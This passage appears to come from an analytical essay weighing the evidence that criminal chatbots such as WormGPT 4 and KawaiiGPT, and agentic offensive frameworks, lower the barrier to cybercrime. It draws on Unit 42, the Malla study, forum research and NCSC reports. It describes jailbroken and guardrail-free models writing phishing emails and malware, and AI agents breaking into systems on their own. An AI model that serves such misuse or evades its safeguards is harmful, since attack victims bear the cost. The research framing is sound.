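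Unit 42 asks governments for standards and frameworks that address malicious models and promote practices such as regular security audits. These would reach companies that release or host models under their own names. An audit could, for example, check whether xAI would notice someone reselling Grok as a criminal chatbot, but an anonymous seller on Telegram has no reason to submit to one. Unit 42 makes no specific recommendation for Telegram or GitHub, although WormGPT 4's sellers relied on Telegram and KawaiiGPT's creator used both.

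Unit 42 asks researchers to work together across borders against the services that sellers use to make money from malicious LLMs. This approach suits WormGPT 4, which needs paying customers, much better than KawaiiGPT, which has no sales to disrupt. It would work whether WormGPT 4 is a wrapper or has its own model, since the seller has to collect payments either way. Pressure on a seller can also work quickly, as it did with the original WormGPT, though a replacement was on sale a day later.

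## Do such tools lower the barrier to cybercrime?

Unit 42 argues that language models are dual-use, since a model that can write fluent prose can also write a phishing email, and one that can debug a company's software can also debug malware. In its view, a harmless research tool often differs from a dangerous one only in its developer's intent and its guardrails. Without guardrails, it argues, anyone with an internet connection and a basic grasp of prompting could do things that used to take expertise, so unskilled people could attack more targets, faster and with better material.

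The argument combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. Unit 42's tests partly support the claim that the tools can produce attack material, at least simple scripts and messages. Unit 42 didn't compare the tools with alternatives such as ready-made scripts and ordinary chatbots, which it would need to do to show that beginners gain from them. It gives subscriber and user counts as evidence that attackers are using the tools, but no incidents.

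Whether the barrier has fallen depends mainly on how these tools compare with what criminals can already get, and that comparison is missing. Someone who can already download or rent working malware gains little from a chatbot that writes a rudimentary version. Researchers could test this by setting beginners the same tasks on a sealed network, giving some of them WormGPT 4, others a mainstream chatbot and the rest a search engine, and counting the tasks each group completed.

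### The services of 2023

Lin and colleagues tested many more products for the *Malla* study than Unit 42 did, but their results are now out of date. They identified eight models behind the services and free projects in their 2023 sample, and six of those models came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' own advertisements, which should have favoured the sellers, and submitted each one three times to each of the nine services they had obtained. The share of malicious-code responses that compiled ranged from 5% for XXXGPT to 67% for EscapeGPT. Code that compiles is valid but may not do what the user wanted. Nearly all the code that compiled also got past the antivirus scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners at once. Two security professionals examined 30 samples that had passed both tests and found that 26 were malicious and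 four did something harmless, such as processing text.

Price was a poor indicator of quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month, but only 22% of its code responses compiled, compared with 57% for Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

The services did much worse when they had to break into a particular system. Lin and colleagues asked for programs to exploit two publicly documented flaws in VICIdial, an open-source call-centre system, and set up a vulnerable copy to test them on. Of the 50 programs they got, 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw, and another eight fetched a web page about it. The services did write some working exploits for a training platform of deliberately vulnerable programs, so they could handle textbook examples. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that people with limited technical skills can now produce complicated attacks, but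 this experiment is evidence against that, at least for the tools of 2023.

Phishing should have been easier for these tools, since it depends on the fluent writing that Unit 42 emphasizes. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people genuine emails, phishing emails from the criminal services, and phishing emails from before GPT-3.5's release. Participants flagged 78% of the services' emails as phishing and 69% of the older ones. The gap was wider for websites, at 73% against 58%. However, participants also flagged almost four in ten of the genuine emails, and they saw no sender addresses or links, which often give away a real phishing email.

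The likely reason for the gap is the emails' urgency, not their grammar. About 77% of the services' emails urgently asked for account details, a transfer or something similar, compared with only 30% of the older ones, which more often invited the reader to get in touch or open a document. KawaiiGPT's fake bank warning, with "Urgent" in the subject line, uses the approach that made participants suspicious. Correct spelling alone doesn't make a phishing email persuasive, although better models may have overcome this problem since 2023.

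None of these results cover WormGPT, because its seller never delivered the access the researchers had paid for. The sellers of FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT didn't either. Lin and colleagues did trace payments to WormGPT totaling $28,325 in under two months. The researchers say the amounts matched its prices, but that is hard to reconcile with the 57 Ethereum payments, which averaged only about $27, far less than a month's subscription. Almost all the money came in bitcoin, though, so the total still shows real demand, even if it can't show that buyers got anything useful, or even access.

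One sign of heavier use is that the malicious projects on FlowGPT, a public site for sharing chatbots, averaged 10,603 uses each, nearly three times the figure for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. But those counts also include people who want unfiltered chatbots for sexual role play and other things that aren't cybercrime.

### What forum members say about the tools

If beginners were benefiting a lot from AI, some of them would probably talk about it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such accounts in CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from the cybercrime underground. Their searches found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

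Forum members showed plenty of interest in "Dark AI", the researchers' name for chatbots that sellers advertise as having no guardrails. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which a tool discussed crime, mostly in very general terms. They wrote much less about using the tools. Many reviewers did not find them particularly useful, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that members had successfully used them to learn to hack or to build something that worked. Discussion of Dark AI had been falling since early 2024, and WormGPT, the best-known name, was always mentioned in fewer than 25 threads at a time.

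Hughes and colleagues think this is because coding skill wasn't much of a barrier in the first place. Most cybercrime already relies on scripts, templates and exploits that other people wrote, and anyone who can't use them can pay for a service. The harder part is the dull work of keeping servers running, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into cash. In their view, a basic script written by a chatbot competes with scripts that people have already tried. The chatbot's script may still have some advantage over the free ones, because sellers tend to give a script away only once it has become less effective.

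Newcomers join forums partly to belong to a community of hackers, and Hughes and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't replace that community, however freely it answers questions.

Members did report success with ordinary programming, often for their day jobs or hobbies. In 2024 one of them tried ten scripts for downloading emails and sending himself a list of their subject lines. He couldn't get any to work properly, but ChatGPT wrote a working one at the first attempt. That script was similar to the email-stealing script KawaiiGPT wrote for Unit 42, which illustrates the dual-use problem and suggests that much of the programming behind a crime can be done without a criminal chatbot.

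Experienced members said people needed to understand code to benefit, because otherwise they couldn't tell which part had broken or ask the model to fix it. A few posted AI-assisted malware and got mocked for it.

From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream models were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and less capable. This supports Unit 42's assumption that guardrails hinder attackers. It also means a product without guardrails could be worth paying for if its model were good enough.

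In a second sample, which ran to 10 July 2026, Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had started using Claude, Anthropic's model, for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain words and the model writes it. They used it mostly for the generic software that any illegal business needs. Beginners complained a lot, and the researchers concluded that only people who already had skills were using it effectively. Members would announce that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complain that they couldn't make money from it, as one would expect if writing the program had never been the main obstacle.

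The study didn't count how many beginners succeeded or failed. The researchers used a language model to sort the threads, and it labelled 106 as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, but they found such labels wrong in almost every case and didn't use them. The conclusion therefore depends on the researchers' own reading of the threads, and the model had picked out about four-fifths of those in the main sample.

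A bigger objection is that anyone can join these forums, while serious criminals may talk only in private groups. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people who do well with AI may keep quiet. They reply that a method that worked would normally lead to tools, guides and services for sale, which would spread to the forums. That is a good argument about methods people can profit from selling, but a weaker one about fraudsters who earn more by keeping a method secret. The researchers also say their data offers little direct insight into AI-assisted fraud against companies, so they haven't tested what Unit 42 says about business email compromise. WormGPT 4 had been on sale for only about ten weeks when the main sample ended, and many of its followers were on Telegram.

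### Security companies' incentives

Hughes and colleagues distrust the security industry's case studies because companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". Unit 42's 2025 article is open to this criticism because it makes so much of its subscriber counts. The incentive is a reason to check the article's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Lin and colleagues, who are academics with nothing to sell, also call WormGPT's modest revenue "staggering".

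Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is much less alarming than the article on WormGPT 4. Its researchers collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them in records from customers' devices. Seven of those were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research teams think was partly written with an LLM, and its developer had compiled all seven within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 concludes that AI makes malware easier to create but hasn't so far solved the problem of getting it into a defended system. It also says its products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, so the company can benefit commercially from reassuring studies as well as alarming ones.

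The figure of 12 is probably too low as a measure of AI's role in malware. The researchers searched for exact copies of known files, so they would have missed new versions of the same program, which LLMs make easy to produce. Malware that nobody had recognized as AI-written wouldn't have been among the 405. The device records also stop in June 2025, before anyone had identified KawaiiGPT or begun advertising WormGPT 4. However, some samples had only a loose connection to AI, such as a file that criminals distributed alongside AI-themed bait, and counting these overstates AI's role.

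Industry data can also support the sceptics. Hughes and colleagues describe a study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette of 160 forum threads collected by security companies. The study found that forum members mostly tried to jailbreak or adapt mainstream AI tools, and very few had any success with custom-made criminal ones.

### AI in attacks during 2026

Much of this evidence predates a rapid change in autumn 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials were still saying much the same on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted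 attacks since September. These statements may not conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can increase by replacing manual ones, and incidents often take weeks to come to light.

The NCSC's announcement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns what the agency calls "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which an AI model operates hacking tools by itself. Their developers meant them for authorized security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the best known of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned of its use by both criminals and state-sponsored groups. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that security companies are also tracking the rise in AI-assisted hacking.

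The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks' availability, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker with access to such a model or reseller does not need a chatbot marketed to criminals. The frameworks are also a clearer case of dual use than WormGPT 4, because people built them to find weaknesses for defence and attackers now use them to find weaknesses too.

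These frameworks may also do more for beginners than a chatbot can. WormGPT 4 returns a script, but the user has to run it, notice what went wrong and work out a correction, which is where the beginners on the forums got stuck. According to the NCSC, the frameworks search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. They can also help with the break-in, which the two chatbots Unit 42 studied left almost entirely to the user. During security evaluations over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems, and Martin reports that most used basic methods, including reusing exposed login details.

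Unit 42 may turn out to be right about the barrier, but because of different tools. The NCSC's evidence doesn't establish this yet. The agency compares the frameworks with human attackers who lack them, so it is unclear how many users are beginners and how many are experienced criminals getting more done. It says that the attackers are exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools the AI operates were already available to a typical attacker. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. For now, the frameworks are also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

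Some security companies blame AI for a rise in attacks beyond what they can handle, though others disagree (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (October 2026) follows one attacker who used AI to coordinate the theft of login details, plan fraud involving internet phone calls and extract data from databases. The AI products it names are DeepSeek, a general-purpose model, and Hermes Agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks. Unit 42's earlier article on WormGPT 4 had lacked a case of this kind. The case is good evidence that criminals use AI for several stages of their work and for more than one kind of crime. But it is only one case, so it provides little evidence of how common this is or what the attacker could have done without AI.
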